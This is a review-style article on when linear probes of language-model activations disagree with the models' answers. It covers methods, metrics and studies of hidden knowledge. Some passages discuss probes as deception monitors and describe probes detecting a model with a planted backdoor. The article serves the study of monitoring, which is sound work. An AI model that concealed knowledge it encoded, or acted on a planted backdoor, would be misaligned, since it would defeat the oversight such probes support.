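# Disagreements between internal probes and behaviour in language models

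## What does it mean for a probe and a model's behaviour to disagree?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Its prediction can contradict the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model was asked "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gave high probability to the wrong answer, "yes", while a probe on its activations predicted "no".

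Interest in such cases comes largely from people who want to monitor models. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that the last stage of training rewards answers people accept and never directly supervises the activations, so what the activations encode could differ from what the model says. Linear probes also take little compute, and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes them as a candidate tool for detecting deception. Such a monitor is useful only where it disagrees with the output, since otherwise reading the output would be enough. Whether a given disagreement reveals a problem with the output or an error in the probe is harder to settle than the Sting example suggests. It depends on what the probe learned from and on which output counts as the model's answer.

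### What a probe reads

Models of the transformer type, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the activations. They pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, they write its value at layer ℓ as

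h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, Attn_k is a step that moves information between token positions, and MLP_k is a step that transforms each position on its own.

A probe reads activations at one layer and one token position, and its results depend on which ones. Villuri and colleagues gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and trained probes to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Probes on the first four layers did little better than guessing, while those from layer 16 on separated the two kinds almost completely. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models and read the activations at the full stop that ends each sentence. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes mainly reflected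 the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Trying many layers and positions and reporting the best result also makes a probe look better than it is, so Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using training data alone.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

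p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of 2 gives p = 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Logistic regression, the usual method, searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the training labels most probable. The difference-of-means method instead averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, and takes the vector from the false average to the true one, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as the direction of truth. Once the data are centred, the probe is p = σ(θ·h).

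Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer the simpler difference-of-means probe to logistic regression. Suppose the activations also vary with another feature, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its weights to cancel the interference, which gives a good classifier but turns the weights away from the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone could not show which direction was better.

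The labels come from outside the model. Marks and Tegmark filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. Liu and colleagues took question–answer pairs from public datasets that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Villuri and colleagues made invalid conclusions by changing one element of a valid one, for example by negating it, so the label is certain by construction. In each case, a probe is "right" if it matches the researcher's label on examples held back from training, which does not by itself show that it detects what the model believes. The labels can also fit more than one property. Jayabahu's experiments use a game in which a model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the ally examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on them could be detecting either property.

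Liu and colleagues note that their probe learned from many labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any. We should therefore expect the probe to have some advantage, which need not mean that the model was withholding information.

### What counts as behaviour

"What the model answered" can mean several things, some much closer to the activations than others.

The logit margin is the behavioural measure closest to a probe. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, or logit, and the margin is the score of one answer minus that of the other, for instance YES minus NO. Villuri and colleagues write it as m = u·h_L, where h_L is the final activation vector and u is the difference between the model's output weights for the two words. This has the form of a linear probe and differs only in that its weights come from the model's training rather than from a researcher's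 labels.

Forced choice comes next. It allows only the two answers and picks one by the sign of the margin, so margins of 0.1 and 10 both become YES. The answer depends on the margin, and the margin depends on the final activations, so each step can lose information about the right answer but cannot add any.

Free text is harder to compare with a probe than forced choice is, because the model may write something that is neither answer. The 8-billion-parameter model that Villuri and colleagues tested was right on 94.3% of items under forced choice and 84.8% in free text, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Scoring those replies as errors will produce a larger disagreement with the probe than using the margin between YES and NO, even with the same model and questions.

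A judge's rating is the most indirect measure of behaviour. Properties such as harmfulness or deceptiveness can't be determined from a single word, so a person or a second model reads the text and scores it. The judge's mistakes can then look like disagreements between probe and model. Automatic marking can mislead in a similar way. Villuri and colleagues found that rule-of-thumb labels for whether a free-text answer was correct could by themselves produce an apparent probe signal.

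### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A probe outputs a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. For example, a detector meant to flag false statements might score three false ones at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three true ones at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags two of the false statements and one of the true ones. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases flagged, which here is one in three true statements. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears the true statement and still catches the same two false ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three false statements but still flags the true one.

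AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The six statements form nine such pairs, and the false statement scores higher in eight of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A probe with a value far below 0.5 still carries information about the cases. Jayabahu points out that reversing a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe at 0.01 ranks the cases almost perfectly once its scores are reversed.

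A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor when what it detects is rare. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, a probe that catches every lie at a false-positive rate of 1% raises about ten false alarms for every lie it catches. The share of lies caught at a stated, low false-positive rate is a more useful measure of a monitor than AUROC.

Forced choice also has a threshold, at a margin of zero. Accuracy depends on that threshold, whereas AUROC measures only ranking, so comparing a model's accuracy with a probe's AUROC can make the model seem to express far less than it computes. Villuri and colleagues showed their 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid. The model answered YES to all 1,200, for an accuracy of 50.0%, while the probe had an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUROC of 0.964. The model's own margin had an AUROC of 0.887, because the margins were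 in roughly the right order even though they were all on the YES side of zero.

### Three ways to state a disagreement

The simplest way to describe a disagreement is by the gap between the probe's average accuracy and the model's. If the probe is right on 90% of items in a yes/no task and the model is right on 60%, the gap is 30 points. The two then disagree on at least 30% of items and may disagree on more.

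To see why, let c be the share of items that only the model gets right. Only the probe is right on c + 30% of items, because the two shares must differ by the gap in accuracy. The probe and the model therefore disagree on 30% + 2c of items. The probe is wrong on only 10% of items, so c is between 0 and 10%, and the disagreement is between 30% and 50%.

| | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong | Disagree | Kappa |
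|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least disagreement | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Independent errors | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% | 42% | 0 |
| Most disagreement | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% | −0.19 |

The middle row follows the method of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper on comparing the errors of image classifiers with those of people. The method tests whether the overlap in two observers' errors exceeds what would be expected if they made their errors independently. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, expresses the result on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that observers whose accuracies differ by d can agree on at most a share 1 − d of items, and that their kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). This limit is 0.45 for any gap of 30 points, but for accuracies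 of 90% and 60% the highest possible kappa is 0.29. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that such a measure can never be high between two classifiers of very different accuracy. A low kappa between a strong probe and a weak model may therefore reflect only the difference in their accuracies.

In the top row, replacing the model's answers with the probe's corrects 30 errors in every hundred items and introduces none. In the bottom row, the same replacement corrects 40 errors but introduces 10. With more than two possible answers, the range widens further, because the probe and the model can both be wrong and still give different answers.

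We can infer almost nothing about individual items from a small accuracy gap between the probe and the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions drawn from web searches, Liu and colleagues measured 62.5% accuracy for the probe and 61.8% for the model GPT-J, a gap of 0.7 points. With these accuracies, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0.7% to 75.7% of the questions. Measuring the actual disagreement rate requires both verdicts on each question.

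The third way is to correlate scores, such as the probe's output with the logit margin or with a judge's rating from 1 to 10. This suits behaviour that comes in degrees, but it ignores thresholds, so it can conflict with the per-item rate. If the margin exceeds the probe's sum w·h + b by 5 on every item, and the sums all lie between −4 and 4, the correlation is perfect, but the model answers YES every time and contradicts the probe wherever the probe's output is NO. Conversely, two unrelated scores that are both positive on every item have no correlation but never disagree.

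### Two directions

A disagreement rate also combines events that call for different responses. In some cases, the probe signals a problem but the output shows none. This happens in the Sting case, where nothing in the word "yes" marks it as false, and when a lie detector fires on a plausible sentence. The probe may have found a real problem or produced a false positive. Comparing it with the text again will not settle which, so independent evidence is needed, such as the true answer or knowledge of how the experimenters set the model up.

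The opposite disagreement occurs when the output is wrong or harmful but the probe does not flag it. The activations may lack the information the probe needs. A truth probe cannot flag an error when the model has never computed the right answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to verify where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, which their model could not follow, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. Alternatively, the information may be there but the probe misses it, because its training examples were too different from the case being tested or because a straight line cannot separate the two classes. For this reason, Barez and colleagues list concluding from low probe accuracy that "the property is not encoded" among the improper uses of probes.

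It is not rare for the model to be right when the probe is wrong. On BoolQ and on SciQ, a set of science questions, Liu and colleagues found this nearly as often as the reverse. They also sorted the mismatches by how confident the probe and the model each were. Even without that breakdown, their result is evidence against treating the probe as the truth and the output as a distortion of it. A study that counts only the items where the probe is right and the model is wrong will make the activations look better informed than they are.

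### Decodable information and used information

Even when the probe is right, the model is wrong and the labels are sound, it does not follow that the model had the answer and failed to use it. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), attributes this difficulty to the fact that researchers train the model for one task and later train the probe for another, on saved activations. The probe's accuracy describes those activations and does not show whether the model uses the same information to produce its answer.

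In an experiment described in Belinkov's review, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations. Activations evidently carry a good deal of information that the task does not require.

An earlier worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No property of language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's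 tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It gained a tenth of a point on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise, which is a large part of the case for linear probes. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points to 31.4.

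Belinkov observes that the design suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, which include truth and deception. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the design for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Villuri and colleagues instead compare their probe with methods that use only the text. On the logic task, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964,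 compared with 0.642 for a separate text-encoding model and 0.759 for a measure of word overlap.

Passing such controls makes it more credible that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene. In steering, the most common intervention, they add a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B as it labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. Adding the difference-of-means direction found from statements about cities moved the model's output for false statements 77% of the way to its output for true ones. The logistic-regression direction from the same data moved it 13% of the way, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

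A monitor may not need to read a direction that the model uses. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect that a property is present. They cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Simple linear probes detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, even though their training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

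## How often does a probe find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one?

Researchers first measured these disagreements on factual questions, where they can score the probe and the model against the same known answer. On a yes/no question, a random guess is right half the time when the model is wrong. A probe's correct answers are therefore informative only if it corrects more of the model's answers than it makes wrong, or if it finds the right answer among many candidates, where guessing would rarely succeed.

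### Early evidence

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to answer yes/no questions from a model's activations without using correct answers or the model's own output. They worried that a model trained to imitate human text would repeat human misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings would make errors the raters could not spot. A probe could still find the right answer in these cases if the activations tracked the truth.

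Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. It then looks for a linear probe whose outputs for the two statements, p⁺ and p⁻, make this sum as small as possible over all the questions:

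(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would also make the first term zero, so the second term rewards confidence. The two terms sum to 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and to 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula doesn't determine which of the two sides is "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one.

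Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the answer the model rated more probable. About half of that gap came from models that favoured one answer regardless of the question. When Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2%, and the gap shrank from 8.4 points to 4.0. The gap also varied between models. CCS was 12.7 points more accurate than T5's adjusted answers but 2.2 points less accurate than RoBERTa's. Several of the datasets test whether a model can identify the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so the averages only partly measure accuracy on factual questions.

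A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing a model that outputs something other than what it encodes. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, expecting the model to continue the pattern. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The gap grew from 1.7 points to 12.9, although the questions and the model's weights were the same. This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model's answers less accurate while its activations remain informative.

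A few months later, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used labelled statements instead. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which read activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising the vocabulary of one subject. However, the hidden layers made the probe more able than a linear one to learn the task by itself, and its accuracy on supplied statements does not show how often it disagreed with the model.

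### Two models and three sets of questions

Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including Azaria and Mitchell's, that liken such mismatches to deception. Liu and colleagues tested whether the comparison holds for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ, science questions from SciQ (each with the right answer and one wrong one), and CREAK, a set of true and false assertions written by crowdworkers. The model had to choose between two options, and the probe was a logistic regression on activations from the final layer. "Combined" in the table is a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities.

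| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe is ahead in all six rows, by between 0.7 and 20.6 points. The two large gaps are both on CREAK, where the models' answers were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

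Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives it 0.45. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, so the probe might give the wrong answer 0.05. The researchers kept this term for consistency with earlier work and did not claim that the models intended anything. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different groups of questions, so each may be unsure about questions that the other gets confidently right.

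Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and the accuracies partly explain why. The probes were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. A calibrated probe is on average as confident as it is accurate, so the BoolQ probe, which was 62.5% accurate, could not often be very confident. On SciQ, GPT-J and its probe were both usually right, so they could contradict each other on at most 27.3% of the questions. On CREAK, by contrast, the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated and their accuracy was close to chance, while the probe was accurate enough to be confident some of the time. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of "deception" cases on CREAK, along with many errors by the probe.

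The combined column is evidence for heterogeneity. If the probe captured everything that the model's output expressed, adding the output back in should help little, but it raised accuracy in four of the six rows. The largest gain was for GPT-J on SciQ, where it added 1.9 points to the 4.5 that the probe had already gained. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement on SciQ as nearly as large as the probe's own, but by their figures it is less than half as large.

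The probe had learned from labelled examples, so Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model still trailed the original model's probe by 1.7 points on BoolQ, but beat it by 6.9 points on SciQ and by 4.0 on CREAK, where the original model had trailed by 12.4. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as how to do a task, so this result does not prove that the original model had the answers. But it does make unfamiliarity with the task a better explanation of the CREAK gap than anything resembling a lie.

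### Choosing among the model's own answers

GPT2-XL and GPT-J only had to choose between two options. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had newer models write free-form answers. They tested Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b on ten datasets, using both the base version of each model and the "instruct" version, which is trained to follow instructions. Their probes predicted whether the answer a model had just written was right.

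In free text, researchers have to choose which token to probe. Earlier work mostly used the last token of the prompt or the response. Orgad and colleagues used the exact answer token, the part of the response that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe for Mistral-7b-instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. Output-based scores also improved when they focused on the same tokens, with the best rising from 0.66 to 0.75. A study that reads the probe at the answer but averages output probabilities over the whole response would therefore overstate the gap between the two methods.

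The gap depended heavily on the questions. On TriviaQA, the probe for the base version of Llama-3-8b and the lowest token probability within the answer both had an AUROC of 0.82. On Winobias, a set of pronoun puzzles built around gender stereotypes, the same model's probe reached 0.91, while no output-based score exceeded 0.53.

A probe can detect that a model's answer is wrong without being able to identify the right one. At the end of the TriviaQA question, before Mistral-7b-instruct had written anything, a probe predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. It could have reached that score by detecting only that a question was hard. To test whether the probe could tell right from wrong answers to the same question, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and selected the one the probe scored highest. Each cell below gives the accuracy of three answers,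 in this order: the model's answer under greedy decoding (taking the likeliest token at every step), the most frequent of the 30, and the probe's choice.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 63 / 65 / 62% | 25 / 49 / 60% | 69 / 62 / 83% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 63 / 67 / 71% | 55 / 57 / 70% | 77 / 77 / 79% |
| Llama-3-8b | 66 / 68 / 68% | 30 / 62 / 70% | 73 / 66 / 84% |
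| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 69 / 71 / 73% | 89 / 91 / 91% | 75 / 76 / 83% |

On TriviaQA, the probe did between 3 points worse and 4 points better than taking the most frequent answer. The improvements on mathematical word problems and Winobias were often much larger. Some of the gain over greedy decoding came from the sampling alone. For instance, majority vote raised Llama-3-8b's accuracy on the mathematics questions from 30% to 62%, and the probe added another 8 points.

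The small overall change on TriviaQA combines large gains on some questions with large losses on others. Orgad and colleagues picked out questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of its samples, but the right answer at least once. The probe chose the right answer to between 27% and 53% of these questions, depending on the model, while greedy decoding was right on 3% to 12%. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, and the probe chose Blaenavon. These results are the closest we have to a direct answer for general-knowledge questions, but they apply only to questions selected because the model's most common answer was wrong and the right one was among its samples. On questions that Mistral-7b-instruct usually but not always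 got right, a majority vote was right 99% of the time and the probe 89%.

Researchers also couldn't expect one probe to work everywhere. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. After they reversed any that ranked the cases backwards, most probes had AUROCs above 0.5, but they had hardly any advantage over the best output-based score. The probes transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent several kinds of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. A simpler interpretation is that much of what transfers is the model's uncertainty, which its output already expresses.

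### Right answers that the model never gives

A probe can only select from the sampled answers, so Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, added the correct answer when the model had not produced it. They also defined knowledge formally so that they could measure the probe and the output in the same way.

For a question q, suppose there is a set of right answers (with different wordings of the same one) and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S gives each candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to S, is

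K_q(S) = (right–wrong pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

K resembles an AUROC computed within a single question. Gekhman and colleagues call a K of 1 full or perfect knowledge. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method's average K exceeds that of every external method by more than a margin, which they set with a test of statistical significance.

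The researchers tried three external methods. The first was the model's probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "True". The internal method was a linear probe.

In their worked example, the question is who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were right, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four were wrong, which gave eight pairs to rank. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The generation probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the length-adjusted version two and P(True) five. The probe ranked all eight correctly, which counts as "perfect knowledge" because the term requires only correct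 ranking, not confidence in any answer. The probe's scores for the two right answers were 0.465 and 0.080, and the best wrong answer scored 0.065, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate.

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had another language model judge which were right. The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method's, so if the best external K were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70.

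The probe's lead over the best external method was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method throughout, and the lead was small for Llama because P(True) worked well there. A model can therefore be poor at generating an answer but good at recognising it when asked. A study that tested only generation would count that ability as hidden. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the experiment could test only three, so a better way of reading the output probabilities might reduce the 40% figure.

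Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and on 56% of the questions all of them were wrong. When they added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. On 7.2% of all questions, the right answer also had a probability below 0.01. These cases are striking because the right answer could have many wrong candidates to beat.

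The study's design could have produced these results artificially. The model had generated every wrong candidate but not the added correct answer, so a probe might detect that difference instead of correctness. The way Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe makes this unlikely. They took correct examples from the model's greedy decoding and incorrect ones from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely answers more common. If the probe had learned a shortcut from this, it would probably be to favour likely answers, which would count against an answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. Labelling mistakes are a more serious concern, because a single wrongly marked candidate can change a result from perfect to imperfect knowledge or the reverse.

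Hidden knowledge of this kind adds few correct answers. The next table, from the same experiment, gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each way of choosing an answer.

| Way of choosing the answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most probable of the samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's choice among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
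| Probe's choice, right answer always included | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On average, the probe was right on 2.5 more questions in every hundred than greedy decoding. Even when the right answer was always among the candidates, the probe picked it on only 32% of questions. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from the probe, 1.0 point against 3.3 for Llama, which had the smallest gap. K gives credit for every correctly ordered pair, so a probe can raise it a lot by moving right answers from near the bottom of the list to near the top, but accuracy improves only when a right answer reaches first place. Gekhman and colleagues emphasise the 40% gap in K, but the 2.5-point gain is more relevant to anyone hoping to correct a model's errors with a probe.

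### Which questions produce a large gap?

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and output-based scores on different kinds of question, including the 817 in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Four models read correct and incorrect answers to these questions, and Cho and colleagues tested how well each score separated the two. The output-based scores were P(True), token entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and semantic entropy (how much several sampled answers differ in meaning). These had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, so some were worse than guessing. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.94.

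They repeated the comparison for one of the models, Qwen2-7B, on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the fact-checking set FEVER. The internal score here measures whether an answer's activation is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Internal score | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

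On the three ordinary sets, asking the model whether an answer is true, a method called P(True), worked about as well as reading its activations. On TruthfulQA, the internal score barely changed but P(True) fell sharply, which produced the large gap. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because P(True) has an AUROC of 0.64 for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA in Cho and colleagues' other comparison.

Their explanation is that a model picks up a popular misconception from human text and asserts it confidently, so it repeats the misconception both when it answers and when it checks the answer. Measures of uncertainty don't help much, because the model is not uncertain. Average semantic entropy was higher for incorrect answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), as it should be, but the difference was too small to separate them well.

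The earlier results fit the same pattern. GPT-J's probe was less accurate on CREAK than on SciQ (71.0% against 88.6%), but its advantage over the model's own answers was far larger on CREAK, because those answers were no better than chance. The gap is larger on Winobias than on TriviaQA mainly because the output-based scores fail on Winobias. A large gap therefore usually means that something other than ignorance has made the output less accurate. The cause seems to be a misconception on TruthfulQA, an unfamiliar task on CREAK, and a misleading prompt in the UnifiedQA experiment. The obscure names in Gekhman and colleagues' questions are another case, since the model can sometimes recognise an answer that it almost never produces. A probe adds little on questions that a model can already answer and check well.

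The gap on TruthfulQA is nevertheless weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than its size suggests. A probe on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.80 on TruthfulQA. When Cho and colleagues used one fixed method on all four datasets, the AUROC for this model was 0.77 on TruthfulQA but only 0.63 on SciQ and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. A regularity in how TruthfulQA phrases its correct answers would explain these scores more easily than such a small model knowing more about popular misconceptions than about school science. Cho and colleagues did check for simple versions of this problem. A probe that saw only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen.

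Poor transfer between datasets gives more reason for doubt. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone and tested on the three ordinary sets had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets at once raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. A direction that separates misconceptions from corrections may not separate true statements from false ones in general, which is one of the main objections to calling such probes truth detectors.

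These figures also may not apply to much larger models. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to limit compute, and Cho and colleagues' largest had 14 billion. Within a model family, their probes became somewhat more accurate with size, for example from 0.94 for Qwen2-7B to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B. We can't tell from this whether the gap grows, because larger models may also be better at answering and checking their answers.

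## How much of the gap is already visible in the output probabilities?

The scores that a model gives its candidate answers may separate right from wrong even when its answers do not. Anyone who can see the scores could then recover the information without a probe. Villuri and colleagues tested this on a model whose answers contained no information, and found that the scores accounted for most of the gap between probe and answer. It is less clear whether the same holds for factual questions, partly because the largest gaps there come from measures that a simple bias towards one answer cannot affect.

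### One answer to 1,200 questions

The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions in the earlier example. The arguments used 30 logical structures, each in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 valid conclusions. Each valid conclusion had an invalid counterpart that differed by a single change. In 527 of the 600 pairs, the change turned an affirmative statement into a negative one or the reverse. In 27 harder pairs, it swapped two parts of the sentence. For example, a claim that the application builds and the module is tested became a claim that the module builds and the application is tested.

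Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which a program had generated by fixed rules. Swapping the order of the options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy dropped to 38%. The model gave its few NO answers mostly to invalid conclusions, as if it were still responding to the original question.

Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe therefore could not succeed by memorising which structures went with which label. The AUROC of 0.964 given earlier comes from this test, and no structure scored below 0.90. The margin's AUROC of 0.887 improves on chance (0.5) by about five-sixths as much as the probe's does.

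The probe partly detected how plausible the conclusion looked, rather than whether it followed from the premises. When the researchers showed the model only the conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817, because a negated sentence often looks implausible by itself. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion was a natural sentence made of the same words with their roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

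### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can rank conclusions well and still answer YES to all of them. Suppose, for example, that valid conclusions have margins near 6 and invalid ones have margins near 4. Under forced choice, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it answers YES every time, although a threshold of 5 would separate the two groups. If the margins overall have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the mean is about 4.5 standard deviations above 0. The corresponding distance for Qwen3-0.6B was 4.6 standard deviations.

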